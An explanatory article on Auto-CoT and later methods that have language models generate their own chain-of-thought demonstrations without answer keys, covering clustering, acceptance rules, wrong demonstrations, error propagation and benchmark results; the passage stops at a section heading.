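# Automatically generated chain-of-thought demonstrations when no answers are available to check them

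## Chain-of-thought demonstrations and what it means to have no answers to check

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a large language model to write out intermediate steps before it answers a question. One common form puts a few worked examples before the question for the model to imitate. In early 2022 researchers wrote these examples by hand. Later that year, a method called Auto-CoT had the model write them instead. The model solves some questions from the task, and its solutions become the examples in the prompt. Nobody supplies the correct answers, so some of the examples are wrong, and the prompt doesn't mark which ones.

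### One question, three prompts

Megan collects 11 pieces of candy from the neighbors and gets 5 more from her sister. She eats 8 a day. How many days does the candy last?

The answer is 2. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) asked text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, a version of this question. The model replied "3 days" when given only the question. When they began its answer with "Let's think step by step", it added 11 and 5 to get 16, split the 16 into two days of 8, and answered 2. When they instead put eight worked examples before the question, it wrote 11 + 5 = 16, then 16 / 8 = 2, and again answered 2.

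The worked examples came from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). One of them asks how many lollipops Jason gave Denny if he started with 20 and has 12 left. The steps are that Jason had 20 and now has 12, so he gave away 20 - 12 = 8, and the answer is 8. The question, steps and answer together are a *demonstration* (many papers write "exemplar"), and the steps alone are the *rationale*. *In-context learning* means that a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to the model itself. *Manual chain of thought* is prompting with demonstrations that people wrote, and *zero-shot chain of thought* is asking for steps without showing any demonstrations.

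Kojima and colleagues also tried the eight examples with the steps cut out, so that only questions and answers remained. The model went back to "3 days". The same pattern holds over whole test sets, here MultiArith (600 short word problems that need more than one step) and GSM8K (a harder set of grade-school problems):

| Prompt | Megan's candy | MultiArith, % correct | GSM8K, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
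| Question alone | 3 (wrong) | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Eight examples, answers only | 3 (wrong) | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 2 (right) | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Eight examples with rationales | 2 (right) | 93.0 | 48.7 |

So most of the benefit of a demonstration comes from its rationale, and Wei and colleagues narrowed down why. With LaMDA, a Google model of 137 billion parameters, manual chain of thought raised accuracy on GSM8K from 6.5% to 14.3%. Accuracy was only 6.4% when a row of dots replaced the steps in the demonstrations, and 6.1% when the steps came after the answer. The steps apparently need to have content and come before the answer, which is a reason to worry about errors in them.

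These are all 2022 models. Since OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, developers have trained many models to write out their reasoning unprompted. Whether those models still benefit from demonstrations is a separate question.

### Why hand the writing to a model

Zero-shot chain of thought needs no written demonstrations, but in the table it trails manual chain of thought by 14 points on MultiArith and 8 on GSM8K. Manual chain of thought requires someone to write new demonstrations for each kind of task. Borrowing demonstrations from another task can lower accuracy. Kojima and colleagues took demonstrations from CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and used them on MultiArith. Accuracy was 27.0%, compared with 88.2% with matching demonstrations and 78.7% with none. Much of the drop seems to come from the mismatch in answer format. On AQuA, a set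 of multiple-choice algebra problems, the same borrowed demonstrations gave 31.9%, only slightly below the 33.5% of zero-shot chain of thought.

Even within one task, a model's accuracy depends on who writes the demonstrations. In a study by Wei and colleagues, three annotators, labeled A, B and C, each wrote rationales for the same questions. In one task, a coin starts heads up, several people each flip it or leave it alone, and the model has to say whether it is still heads up. LaMDA scored 99.6% with Annotator A's rationales and 71.4% with Annotator C's, where guessing gets about 50%. *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Auto-CoT, cites this 28.2-point gap as a sign of how much depends on good demonstrations.

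It is an extreme case, though. On GSM8K, the three annotators' rationales scored 14.3%, 15.5% and 17.6%, and the highest score came from Annotator C's, which did worst on the coin task. Annotator C's coin score also varied a lot when only the order of the demonstrations changed (a standard deviation of 11.1 points over five orders), so some of the 28-point difference may be due to chance.

An anecdote in the appendix of Wei and colleagues' paper is perhaps the better argument for automation. They wanted a prompt that would make a model reverse a list of five items. Two co-authors tried their best and failed, but a third wrote one that worked perfectly. Wei and colleagues suggested having a language model generate the rationales, and possibly tuning the result on a validation set, a set of questions with known answers. Auto-CoT has a language model generate the rationales but doesn't tune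 the result on a validation set.

### Embeddings, clusters and votes

Three standard tools come up throughout this literature.

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Auto-CoT uses the embedding model from *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019), which cut the time needed to find the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences from about 65 hours to about 5 seconds.

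*K-means clustering* sorts points, such as embeddings, into k groups. It starts with k provisional centers, assigns each point to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The user must choose k, and Auto-CoT sets it to the number of demonstrations wanted, usually eight.

*Self-consistency* means sampling several solutions to a question, with some randomness so that they differ, and taking the most common final answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced it. With 40 samples per question, it raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

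### What comes with the questions

How far anyone can check a generated demonstration depends on what information came with the question.

**Questions only.** This is the situation Auto-CoT assumes. Zhang and colleagues give their method a set of test questions and no training data. The benchmarks do have answer keys, but the method never sees them; the researchers use them afterwards to score the results. (They describe this as the usual assumption in earlier chain-of-thought work. That is a little generous, since Wei and colleagues drew on training sets for AQuA, CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA.)

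Some checks are possible without an answer key. A simple program can test whether the solution has an answer, whether that answer appears in the rationale, and whether the rationale is suspiciously long. It can also redo the arithmetic. When Wei and colleagues recomputed the equations in LaMDA's rationales with a few lines of Python, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 14.3% to 17.8%. But recomputing only catches arithmetic errors, so it would miss a rationale that correctly computes 8 + 5 = 13 when the question called for 8 - 5. Other options are to ask a model to criticize the steps, or to sample several solutions and see whether they agree.

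Using agreement among a model's answers in place of an answer key assumes that its wrong answers will differ from one another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains that even if a model is right only 30% of the time, the correct answer can still win the vote, provided the wrong answers are spread over many values. Sometimes, though, the wrong answers match. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) prints three solutions to a word problem that comes down to 696 × 7/8. One reaches the correct answer, 609, but the other two both reach 612, so a vote among the three would return 612. If a model made this mistake 40% of the time and was right 30% of the time, taking more samples would only make 612 more certain to win.

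When questions come with ground-truth answers, meaning answers known to be correct from a source other than the model, one can discard the generated solutions whose final answers don't match. STaR, a 2022 method by Zelikman and colleagues, selects rationales this way. One can also test a whole prompt by running it on these questions and counting the correct answers. An answer key doesn't include the steps, so a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning still passes.

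**Questions with answers and human rationales.** The GSM8K and AQuA training sets include solutions written by people. One can compare generated steps with these solutions, or use the solutions themselves as demonstrations instead of generating any.

The difference can reverse which method looks best. Zhang and colleagues tried choosing, for each test question, the most similar other questions as demonstrations. With human rationales, this beat manual chain of thought by 48.0% to 46.9% on GSM8K and by 39.7% to 35.8% on AQuA. On MultiArith, where the model had to write the rationales itself, the same method reached 82.8%, below both manual chain of thought (91.7%) and randomly chosen demonstrations (86.2%). The datasets differ, so this is not a clean comparison, but it suggests that a selection method that works with labeled data may not work without labels.

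### Three ways a demonstration can be bad

The most obvious defect is a **wrong answer**, and a demonstration that has one is called a *wrong demonstration*. In an example from Kojima and colleagues, Billy has 42 old baseball cards and 3 new ones, and puts 5 on each page of a binder. The model reasoned that the old cards take 9 pages and the new ones 1, and answered 10. The expected answer is 9, because 45 cards fill 9 pages exactly. The model's arithmetic was correct, but it should have counted the old and new cards together. Near misses like this are fairly typical. When Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's wrong solutions to GSM8K problems, they judged 46% of the rationales almost correct, with only a calculation error, a mixed-up symbol or one missing step. The other 54% had major errors of understanding or coherence.

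A demonstration can also have a correct answer and a **faulty rationale**. LaMDA was given a problem about 36 penguins sunbathing in the snow, in which a third go for a swim, another third go into a cave, and the question is how many are left. It calculated twice that a third of 36 is 12, then gave 12 as the answer. It never subtracted the two groups from 36, but the answer was correct because the number left happens to equal the number in each group that went away.

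Incorrect reasoning rarely reaches the right answer by luck when the answer is a free number. Among 50 correct solutions from GSM8K, Wei and colleagues report two such cases in their main text and one in their appendix. They warn that this is much more likely with multiple-choice or yes/no questions. Results from Kojima and colleagues are consistent with this: of 50 correct answers on CommonsenseQA, 22% had an incorrect rationale. Part of that 22% is an artifact of scoring. The model often listed several options instead of choosing one, and the scoring program took the first letter it found. An answer of "B, C, and D" to a question about getting in shape was scored as B, the correct answer.

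The remaining defect is a **mismatch**, an answer that does not follow from its rationale. It sounds odd that a model could reason its way to one number and report another, but zero-shot chain of thought leaves room for it, because it prompts the model twice. The model first writes the rationale. The researchers then feed the rationale back with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" and let the model complete the sentence. In one case PaLM had to work out how much feed a flock of chickens still needed. The rationale correctly arrived at 20 cups and then wandered off into a remark about the distributive property, and the answer that came out was 12. Zhang and colleagues show a case where the rationale never arrives anywhere. Wendy bakes 4 cupcakes and 29 cookies and takes 24 pastries home from a sale. The model set up an equation for the number sold, left it unsolved,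 and answered 29. (She sold 9.)

These defects can occur together. Kojima and colleagues also tried putting an irrelevant line about a good restaurant nearby before the question about Megan's candy. The model wrote that the candy would last 2.2 days, then gave the answer as 2. The rationale is faulty and does not match the answer, which is correct.

The defects are worth keeping apart because different checks catch them. An answer key would reject Billy's 10 pages, the 12 cups of feed and Wendy's 29 pastries, but would accept the penguins and Megan's 2.2 days. One rule Zhang and colleagues use on arithmetic problems, which needs no key, is that the answer must appear in the rationale. That rule would reject the chicken feed, since the number 12 appears nowhere in the reasoning. Taken literally, it would accept Billy's 10 pages and Wendy's 29, which is the number of cookies she baked.

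## How Auto-CoT builds a prompt, step by step

Auto-CoT turns a list of questions without answers into one block of text, usually eight worked examples, that goes before every question on the list. The same model writes the examples and later uses them to answer the questions. Zhang and colleagues describe the method in two short algorithms, and their code, Amazon Science's *auto-cot*, specifies some details that the algorithms omit.

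### The procedure

1. Choose k, the number of demonstrations.
2. Turn each question into an embedding with Sentence-BERT. It produces a vector for each word or piece of a word, and the average of these vectors represents the question.
3. Sort the embeddings into k clusters with k-means.
4. In each cluster, rank the questions by their distance from the cluster's center, nearest first.
5. Give the model the top-ranked question, followed by "Let's think step by step", so that it writes a rationale. Then prompt it again for the final answer.
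6. Check the question, rationale and answer against a few acceptance rules. If they pass, they become the cluster's demonstration. If they fail, repeat step 5 with the next question in the ranking.
7. After the last cluster, join the k demonstrations into one text.
8. To answer a test question, place it after the demonstrations, add "Let's think step by step", and let the model continue.

Steps 1 to 7 happen once per dataset, and step 8 happens once per question. Zhang and colleagues used text-davinci-002 at temperature 0, so the model always picked its most likely next token (a word or part of one). They capped each output at 256 tokens.

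The released script works in a slightly different order. It picks demonstrations from a log of zero-shot solutions to the whole dataset, so on MultiArith the model has already answered all 600 questions before the script selects eight. This was convenient for the researchers because Kojima and colleagues had already published such logs. Someone without a log could follow the steps above and generate solutions only as needed.

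A notebook in the same repository prints a complete prompt for MultiArith. Its eight demonstrations cover topics such as photo albums, Halloween candy and a trivia team, and all eight answers are right. The test question comes last. It is about how many points a player earns for destroying all but 8 of the 11 enemies in a video game level, at 7 points per enemy. The model worked out that the player destroys 3 enemies and correctly answered 21. When given the handwritten demonstrations from Wei and colleagues instead, it multiplied 7 by 11 and answered 77.

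That is a single example, probably chosen because it came out well. The code also adds "Let's think step by step" after the test question for Auto-CoT but not for manual chain of thought, so the two prompts differ in more than their demonstrations.

### The acceptance rules

The question can have at most 60 tokens and the rationale at most 5 steps. On the arithmetic datasets other than AQuA, the model must also have given an answer that appears in the rationale. Zhang and colleagues wanted simple examples like the ones Wei and colleagues had written by hand. They had also noticed that wrong demonstrations often have long questions and rationales.

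The script's versions of these rules are more specific, and a little cruder:

- It counts words separated by spaces, not tokens. The count includes the labels "Q:" and "A:", which leaves 58 words for the question itself.
- It counts lines as steps. If a model writes its whole rationale as one paragraph, that is one step, however long the paragraph. The limit rises from 5 lines to 7 for a task that involves joining the last letters of several names.
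- It looks for the answer in the last sentence or among the last ten words. Within the last sentence it only searches for matching characters, so an answer of 5 would pass if the sentence contained "35".
- The rationale must end in a full stop. This rule isn't in the paper. It catches outputs that broke off when the model reached its length limit.

None of these rules compares the model's answer with the correct one, although by default the script saves both side by side in the output file.

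The rules select short, finished solutions, which lowers the number of wrong demonstrations on nine of the ten datasets, but these solutions can still be wrong. In one GSM8K question, Sloane counts 100 customers entering a store on the first day and 50 more on the second. The three-day total is 500, and the question asks for the third day's count. The correct answer is 250, but the model wrote that Sloane counted 500 customers on the third day. Because the question is short and the answer is in the last sentence, this solution became one of the eight demonstrations for GSM8K.

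AQuA is exempt from the answer check because its answers are letters. In one of its four demonstrations, the question is how much faster a car must go to cover in 10 hours a distance that took 20 hours at 60 km/h. The model's rationale was that the car must go six times as fast, a gain of 300 km/h, but it then chose option C, which is 120 km/h. The car would actually need to go at 120 km/h, a gain of 60 km/h, which isn't among the options. Checking that the chosen option matched the rationale would have caught this error.

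The documentation for Instructor, a Python library for working with language models, describes the same steps of clustering, sorting and selecting. Its only suggested rule for accepting a demonstration is the limit of five reasoning steps.

### A cluster in which the first candidate fails

Suppose one MultiArith cluster contains problems in which someone has two groups of things and some go away. The two solutions below are real outputs, but we assume for illustration that they belong to the same cluster, in this order.

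The question nearest the center is about Wendy's bake sale. The model answered 29, the number of cookies, instead of 9. The question is 31 words long, well within the limit. The rationale restates the problem twice, starts an equation, and stops partway through the word "pastries".

This would pass the answer check because 29 appears in the last sentence. But the rationale seems to have hit the length limit, which would leave it without a closing full stop, and the script would reject it for that.

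The next question is about Gwen, who has 18 math problems and 11 science problems for homework and finishes 24 of them at school. The model adds 18 and 11 to get 29, and concludes that she has 5 left. The question has 30 words, the rationale is short and ends in a full stop, and the last sentence contains a 5. The script accepts the question and rationale as the cluster's demonstration and ignores the cluster's other questions.

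Gwen's answer is correct, but this made no difference. The script would have rejected the bake-sale solution only because it was unfinished. Another MultiArith question describes a restaurant where adults pay $5 and children eat free, and asks what a group of 15, including 8 children, would pay. GPT-3 correctly found that 7 adults cost $35, then mistakenly added the number of children to get $43. If this question had been nearest the center, its solution could have passed every check.

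If every question in a cluster fails, the script moves on to the next cluster, and the prompt has one fewer demonstration.

### How many demonstrations, and which question from each cluster

Zhang and colleagues set k to 8 for six of their ten datasets, 7 for CommonsenseQA, 6 for StrategyQA (yes/no questions that require combining several facts), and 4 for AQuA and the last-letter task. They took these numbers from Wei and colleagues' handwritten prompts, which makes the comparison with manual chain of thought fair but doesn't show that eight is a good number. They don't report how accuracy changes with k, so someone with a new task has little guidance for choosing it.

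Auto-CoT takes one question from each cluster to keep the demonstrations varied. If the model is bad at one type of question, and those questions mostly fall into one cluster, at most one demonstration comes from that cluster.

Zhang and colleagues directly tested the choice of question within a cluster on MultiArith. Accuracy was 93.7% with the questions nearest the cluster centers, 89.2% with random questions from each cluster, and 88.7% with those farthest from the centers. A typical question apparently makes a better example than an unusual one. The test used only demonstrations with correct answers, so the 4.5-point advantage over random selection can't be due to central questions being easier to answer correctly. The test doesn't show whether they are easier, or how much the results would vary with another random draw of questions, and it covers only one dataset.

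Selecting only correct demonstrations required the answer key, which Auto-CoT doesn't have. That may be why the 93.7% here is higher than the 92.0% Auto-CoT scored on MultiArith in the main experiment.

### Results with GPT-3

Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments between July and September 2022, so the scores below are of historical interest. They are the percentage of questions that text-davinci-002 answered correctly.

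| Dataset | Zero-shot chain of thought | Manual chain of thought | Auto-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 78.7 | 91.7 | 92.0 |
| GSM8K | 40.7 | 46.9 | 47.9 |
| AddSub | 74.7 | 81.3 | 84.8 |
| AQuA | 33.5 | 35.8 | 36.5 |
| SingleEq | 78.7 | 86.6 | 87.0 |
| SVAMP | 63.7 | 68.9 | 69.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 64.6 | 73.5 | 74.4 |
| StrategyQA | 54.8 | 65.4 | 65.4 |
| Last letters | 57.6 | 59.0 | 59.7 |
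| Coin flip | 91.4 | 97.2 | 99.9 |

(AddSub, SingleEq and SVAMP are sets of short arithmetic word problems.)

Auto-CoT beats zero-shot chain of thought on every dataset, by 7.9 points on average. It beats manual chain of thought by only about 1 point on average, and most of that lead comes from AddSub and the coin task. On MultiArith the lead is 0.3 points, or about two questions out of 600.

Small leads like these depend on which baseline is used. Zhang and colleagues averaged Auto-CoT over three of their own runs but copied the other columns from earlier papers, taking the manual scores from Wei and colleagues. Kojima and colleagues had measured manual chain of thought with the same model and got 93.0% on MultiArith and 48.7% on GSM8K, which puts Auto-CoT about a point behind on both. The evidence suggests that Auto-CoT works roughly as well as handwritten demonstrations, which was a useful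 result in 2022 because nobody had to write the demonstrations.

Auto-CoT could be expected to do well in this comparison because it builds a new set of demonstrations for each dataset from that dataset's own test questions, whereas Wei and colleagues used the same eight demonstrations for five of the six arithmetic datasets. A few test questions therefore appear in their own prompts, along with the model's earlier answers. This affects only 8 of the 600 questions in MultiArith, so it can't have mattered much there. The closer match in style and subject between the demonstrations and the test questions could matter more.

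Rationales didn't always help. On CommonsenseQA, demonstrations without rationales scored 79.5%, higher than both manual chain of thought and Auto-CoT. On StrategyQA they scored 65.9%, half a point higher than both.

Zhang and colleagues also tested Auto-CoT with Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, on three datasets. Auto-CoT beat manual chain of thought on GSM8K (62.8% versus 59.4%) and AddSub (91.9% versus 84.6%) but did worse on MultiArith (93.2% versus 96.8%). These gaps are larger than with GPT-3. Zero-shot chain of thought scored far lower on all three datasets, with 31.8% on GSM8K.

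### When the questions arrive in batches

Clustering requires a list of questions in advance, and a system that answers users' questions as they come in doesn't have one. Zhang and colleagues describe a streaming version, Auto-CoT*, for this case, which builds up its own list.

When questions arrive in batches, Auto-CoT starts with an empty pool. The model answers the first batch with zero-shot chain of thought, and the method adds each question and its solution to the pool. For each later batch, the method builds demonstrations from the pool in the usual way, uses them to answer the new questions, and adds those questions and their solutions to the pool.

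They tested it on MultiArith in batches of 30 questions. On the first batch, accuracy was necessarily the same as for zero-shot chain of thought. From the second batch on, it was comparable to manual chain of thought. In a later set of slides, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In Language Models*, Zhang describes it as better than manual chain of thought from the second batch on. "Comparable" seems safer, because one question in a batch of 30 changes accuracy by 3.3 percentage points.

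The improvement comes quickly even though the pool contains only 30 solutions at that point, all from zero-shot chain of thought. With eight clusters, each has fewer than four questions on average, so the acceptance rules have few candidates to filter.

From the second batch on, the prompts contain solutions from earlier batches. This could improve the pool over time, since the model is more accurate with demonstrations than without. It could also carry early mistakes forward, because every solution enters the pool, right or wrong, and none is removed. Zhang and colleagues report the accuracy of each batch but don't trace whether particular errors spread.

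### Pattern-CoT: clustering the reasoning

Some later methods keep Auto-CoT's clusters but change the steps that follow. ECHO, for example, has the model rewrite the demonstrations until they share a consistent style, according to *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026). Pattern-CoT instead changes the clusters.

A question's embedding mostly reflects its subject matter. Two problems about seashells may end up in the same cluster even if one requires addition and the other division, and eight clusters on different subjects may all require multiplication. *Enhancing Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Reasoning Patterns* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore clusters the operations in the rationale instead.

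The model first writes a zero-shot rationale for every question. Pattern-CoT then keeps only the operations from each rationale, in order. If a rationale computes 8 + 23 = 31 and then 31 - 8 = 23, the sequence is "+, -". Sentence-BERT embeds these sequences, k-means groups them into clusters, and the method takes one example from each cluster. The prompt contains the original question and full rationale for each example, and the sequences are used only to choose the examples. Like Auto-CoT, Pattern-CoT doesn't check whether the answers are correct.

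The researchers had to list what counts as an operation for each dataset. For four of the arithmetic datasets, they used only the four basic symbols. For GSM8K, they added the words "more", "less", "twice" and "half". For the coin task and a set of questions about dates, they asked GPT-4 for suggestions and got phrases such as "heads up" and "yesterday". The published algorithm keeps a token only if it is on the list, so a rationale that has "48 divided by 8" in words would presumably contribute nothing.

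Pattern-CoT also comes with a formula for the number of demonstrations:

k = ⌈½ × n × (1 + log N)⌉

Here n is the number of operations on the list, N is the number of questions, and the brackets mean rounding up. With logarithms to base 10, MultiArith's 4 operations and 600 questions give k = 8, the same as in Auto-CoT. GSM8K's 8 operations and 1,319 questions give k = 17. The researchers call the formula empirical and don't derive it.

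The comparison between Pattern-CoT and Auto-CoT used eight datasets and two small open models from Meta, with results averaged over five runs. With the same number of demonstrations, Pattern-CoT beat Auto-CoT on all eight datasets with both models. The average gain was 4.5 points with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and 2.1 points with the 13-billion-parameter version. The smaller model's score rose from 65.0% to 71.9% on SingleEq, but only from 27.0% to 27.5% on GSM8K. Using the formula's k raised the GSM8K score to 28.1%.

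Some of the smaller gains may be noise. The formula also gives 8 for AddSub, the same as the standard k, yet the researchers report 65.1% with the standard k and 67.1% with the formula's. Either they used a different k there, or two runs of the same method can differ by 2 points.

Clustering embeddings of the full rationales, rather than just their operations, didn't work as well. With the smaller model, it beat ordinary Auto-CoT on only three of the eight datasets. So stripping out the subject of the question, as Pattern-CoT does, seems to matter.

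The paper uses a word problem to illustrate the researchers' explanation. A vehicle is worth $16,000 this year, which is 0.8 of its value last year, and the question is what it was worth last year. With Auto-CoT's demonstrations, which included several multiplications, the model multiplied 16,000 by 0.8 and answered $12,800. Pattern-CoT's demonstrations included a division, converting 4,900 cents to dollars, and the model divided and got the correct answer, $20,000. When the researchers masked parts of the prompt to see which ones influenced the output, they found that the model tended to follow a pattern that appeared too often in the demonstrations. They analyzed the same example, however, so the result illustrates their explanation more than it tests it.

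The demonstrations were often wrong, including all four for AQuA. On AQuA's five-option questions, accuracy with the smaller model was 28.3%, compared with 24.0% for Auto-CoT.

### Self-ICL: inventing the questions too

Auto-CoT and Pattern-CoT both need a collection of real questions, whereas the method in *SELF-ICL* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) starts from only a single test question and a short description of the task.

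Given the description and the test question, the model first writes three new questions of the same kind. It then answers each one separately, either directly or with zero-shot chain of thought. Finally, the three questions and their solutions go before the test question as demonstrations. This process uses no clusters or acceptance rules, and both the questions and the answers may be flawed.

Invented questions tend to resemble the test question they came from, which is a risk because models are prone to copy the answer from a demonstration that looks very similar to the test question. Chen and colleagues therefore asked for "new", "diverse" and "creative" questions. On most tasks, the resulting questions were about as similar to the test question as randomly chosen real ones. When they removed those words, the invented questions became more similar to the test question and accuracy fell.

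The Self-ICL paper tested its method on 23 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks that earlier models had found difficult. With text-davinci-003, average accuracy rose from 53.2% with zero-shot chain of thought to 55.5% with Self-ICL. Accuracy improved on 16 tasks, stayed the same on 2 and fell on 5. Some tasks changed much more than the average. Accuracy rose from 37.1% to 55.1% on a sarcasm task and fell from 64.8% to 52.0% on a task about working out when someone was free.

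Chen and colleagues found that three real demonstrations scored 55.5%, the same as Self-ICL's three invented ones. The real demonstrations apparently had answers but no rationales, since the paper's cost breakdown lists them under direct prompting, and this makes the tie less impressive. Without rationales, Self-ICL scored 53.9%, somewhat below the real demonstrations but above the 50.8% the model scored with no demonstrations.

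Self-ICL is also expensive because it builds new demonstrations for every test question, while Auto-CoT builds one set and reuses it. Chen and colleagues estimate that their main run with rationales cost $203, about seven times as much as zero-shot chain of thought on the same 5,511 questions.

More recent work still has models invent their examples. In *TATRA* (2026), a prompt for medical multiple-choice questions gives the model a letter from A to E and tells it to write questions for which that letter is correct. The model doesn't have to solve anything, but it can still write a question whose best answer is a different letter.

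## How wrong demonstrations get into the prompt, and how many to expect

Zhang and colleagues ran zero-shot chain of thought on all 600 MultiArith questions, and GPT-3 got 128 of them wrong (21.3%). Auto-CoT takes its demonstrations from solutions like these, so any of the 128 wrong solutions that passes the acceptance rules could end up in the prompt.

Based on the error rate alone, a prompt with eight demonstrations should contain one or two wrong ones. But GPT-3 tended to fail on particular kinds of question, so a prompt with several questions of one such kind can contain the same mistake several times.

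Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) list three kinds of error in zero-shot chain of thought: calculation errors, missing steps and misunderstandings of the question. A model that misreads a phrase in one question will probably misread it in the next, so misunderstandings seem more likely to recur than slips in multiplication, which could happen almost anywhere.

### Cooking the rest of the potatoes

A chef needs to cook 15 potatoes and has already cooked 8. Each potato takes 9 minutes. How long will it take him to cook the rest?

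Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a question in which seven potatoes remain, so the answer is 63 minutes. They placed it after demonstrations built from the most similar questions in MultiArith, and they print two of these demonstrations, both about a chef with potatoes.

In one, he has cooked 7 of 9 potatoes at 3 minutes each, so the rest will take 6 minutes. The model added the time for the cooked potatoes to the time for the uncooked ones, and also got the sum wrong, writing that 7 × 3 + 2 × 3 is 21 when it is 27. In the other, he has cooked 5 of 13 potatoes at 6 minutes each. The model correctly worked out that the remaining 8 would take 48 minutes, but then added the 30 minutes already spent and answered 78.

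After these demonstrations, the model made the same mistake on the test question. It computed 8 × 9 + 7 × 9 and answered 135.

With randomly chosen demonstrations, the model answered 63. The paper prints two of these as well, and both have wrong answers. One is the restaurant bill from the previous section, where the model added the number of children to the price. In the other, Wendy uploads 79 pictures, puts 44 in one album and divides the rest among 5 albums. The model wrote that (79 - 44)/5 is 15. Zhang and colleagues mark this as correct, but the answer is 7. Unless the 15 is a misprint, the model solved the potato problem after two wrong demonstrations. Neither contained the mistake that mattered here, and in the one about albums the model interpreted "the rest" correctly.

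Zhang and colleagues call the copying of errors from similar demonstrations *misleading by similarity*. Wan, Sun and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Self-Adaptive Prompting*, using a different model, the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM. The question in their demonstration is how many of 28 carrots were bad if 12 were good. The rationale reaches the correct answer, 16, but then keeps halving it until it gets to 0. The test question was how much money Henry had left if he started with 11 dollars, received 18 and spent 10. The model correctly reached 19, then kept halving that until it got to 0 too.

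Models can also copy errors from demonstrations that don't resemble the question. Zhang and colleagues tried the unfinished solution about Wendy's bake sale as a demonstration for a potato question. Like the demonstration, the model's solution restated the problem twice, started an equation and gave an answer that didn't follow (72 minutes). Similarity probably matters most for errors of interpretation, since a model can copy a misreading of "the rest" only if the new question also refers to a "rest".

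### Similar questions compared with random ones

The MultiArith experiment mentioned in the first section gives a better idea of how common this is than one pair of examples can. With demonstrations that the model wrote itself, accuracy was 82.8% when the demonstrations used the eight questions most similar to the test question, and 86.2% when they used eight random ones.

Zhang and colleagues had expected similar questions to work well, because choosing similar examples was already popular for tasks with labeled data. Both methods beat zero-shot chain of thought, which scored 78.7%.

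The researchers then looked at the 128 questions that the model had originally got wrong. With similar demonstrations, it still failed on 46.9% of them, compared with 25.8% for random ones. If these percentages come from the same runs as the accuracies, we can also work out how often the demonstrations led the model to get a question wrong that it had previously got right:

| MultiArith questions answered wrongly | Similar demonstrations | Random demonstrations |
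|---|---|---|
| Of the 128 it had got wrong | 60 | 33 |
| Of the 472 it had got right | 43 | 50 |
| Total of 600 | 103 | 83 |

Similar demonstrations did worse than random ones only on questions that the model had previously failed. On the other questions, they did slightly better, but the difference of seven questions is small enough to be chance. A real advantage there would make sense if the model copies good reasoning as well as bad, since a question it can solve probably resembles other questions it can solve.

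These results are consistent with misleading by similarity, but they could also occur if eight similar demonstrations are less useful than eight varied ones, even when all of them are correct. Zhang and colleagues tested this second explanation using human-written rationales. Demonstrations with similar questions scored 48.0% on GSM8K, against 47.6% for random ones, and 39.7% on AQuA, against 36.2%.

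This suggests that similarity isn't harmful when the demonstrations are reliable. But the leads amount to only about 5 of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions and 9 of AQuA's 254, and the datasets differ from MultiArith. A better test, which the paper doesn't report, would compare human rationales with the model's own on the same dataset.

### Where the errors gather

Zhang and colleagues next sorted the 600 MultiArith questions into eight clusters and calculated the zero-shot error rate in each. They call the cluster with the highest error rate, 52.3%, the *frequent-error cluster*, and suggest that the model lacks a skill its questions require.

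Choosing similar demonstrations is especially risky for questions in this cluster. If all eight demonstrations come from it and are wrong at its average rate, about four will be wrong. They may also be wrong in the same way, like the two potato solutions.

Error rates would differ somewhat between clusters by chance. If 128 errors fell at random into eight clusters of 75 questions each, the highest and lowest rates would typically differ by 13 or 14 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues found a difference of 43 points on MultiArith, 46 on AddSub and 48 on SingleEq, so the errors on these datasets seem to concentrate in certain clusters.

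On CommonsenseQA the difference was only 19 points, and chance alone might produce about 10. Its questions are about everyday facts, and it may be harder to predict from a question's topic whether the model will get it right. If so, clustering by topic would separate hard questions from easy ones less well.

### How many wrong demonstrations to expect

The simplest estimate assumes that each demonstration has a 21.3% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. A prompt with eight demonstrations then contains an average of 8 × 0.213 ≈ 1.7 wrong ones. The chance that all eight are correct is 0.787⁸, or about 15%. The chance of exactly one wrong demonstration is 32%, of exactly two 30%, and of three or more 23%.

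On harder datasets, a prompt is very unlikely to contain only correct demonstrations. The zero-shot error rate on GSM8K was 59.3%. At that rate, a prompt with eight demonstrations would have 4.7 wrong ones on average, and the chance that all eight are correct is less than one in a thousand.

Auto-CoT takes one question from each cluster. Zhang and colleagues claim that if there are eight clusters and all the wrong solutions belong to the frequent-error cluster, the chance that all eight demonstrations are correct is better than 7/8 (87.5%).

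This is a mistake. In the case described, the seven demonstrations from the other clusters are certain to be correct, so whether all eight are correct depends on the one from the frequent-error cluster. That cluster has an error rate of 52.3%, so the chance that all eight are correct is 47.7%. The 7/8 is the share of demonstrations guaranteed to be correct, and a prompt with one wrong demonstration still meets that standard.

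The assumption is also too optimistic. The best and worst MultiArith clusters differ by 43 points, which means that even the best has an error rate of about 9%. If all eight clusters were that good, picking a random question from each would give eight correct demonstrations about a quarter of the time. Some clusters are presumably worse, so the real chance is lower.

Clustering alone does little to reduce the number of errors. If the clusters are equal in size, taking one random question from each still gives an average of 1.7 wrong demonstrations. But at most one of them can come from the frequent-error cluster, so if the prompt contains two mistakes, they are less likely to be the same mistake.

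### What the acceptance rules remove

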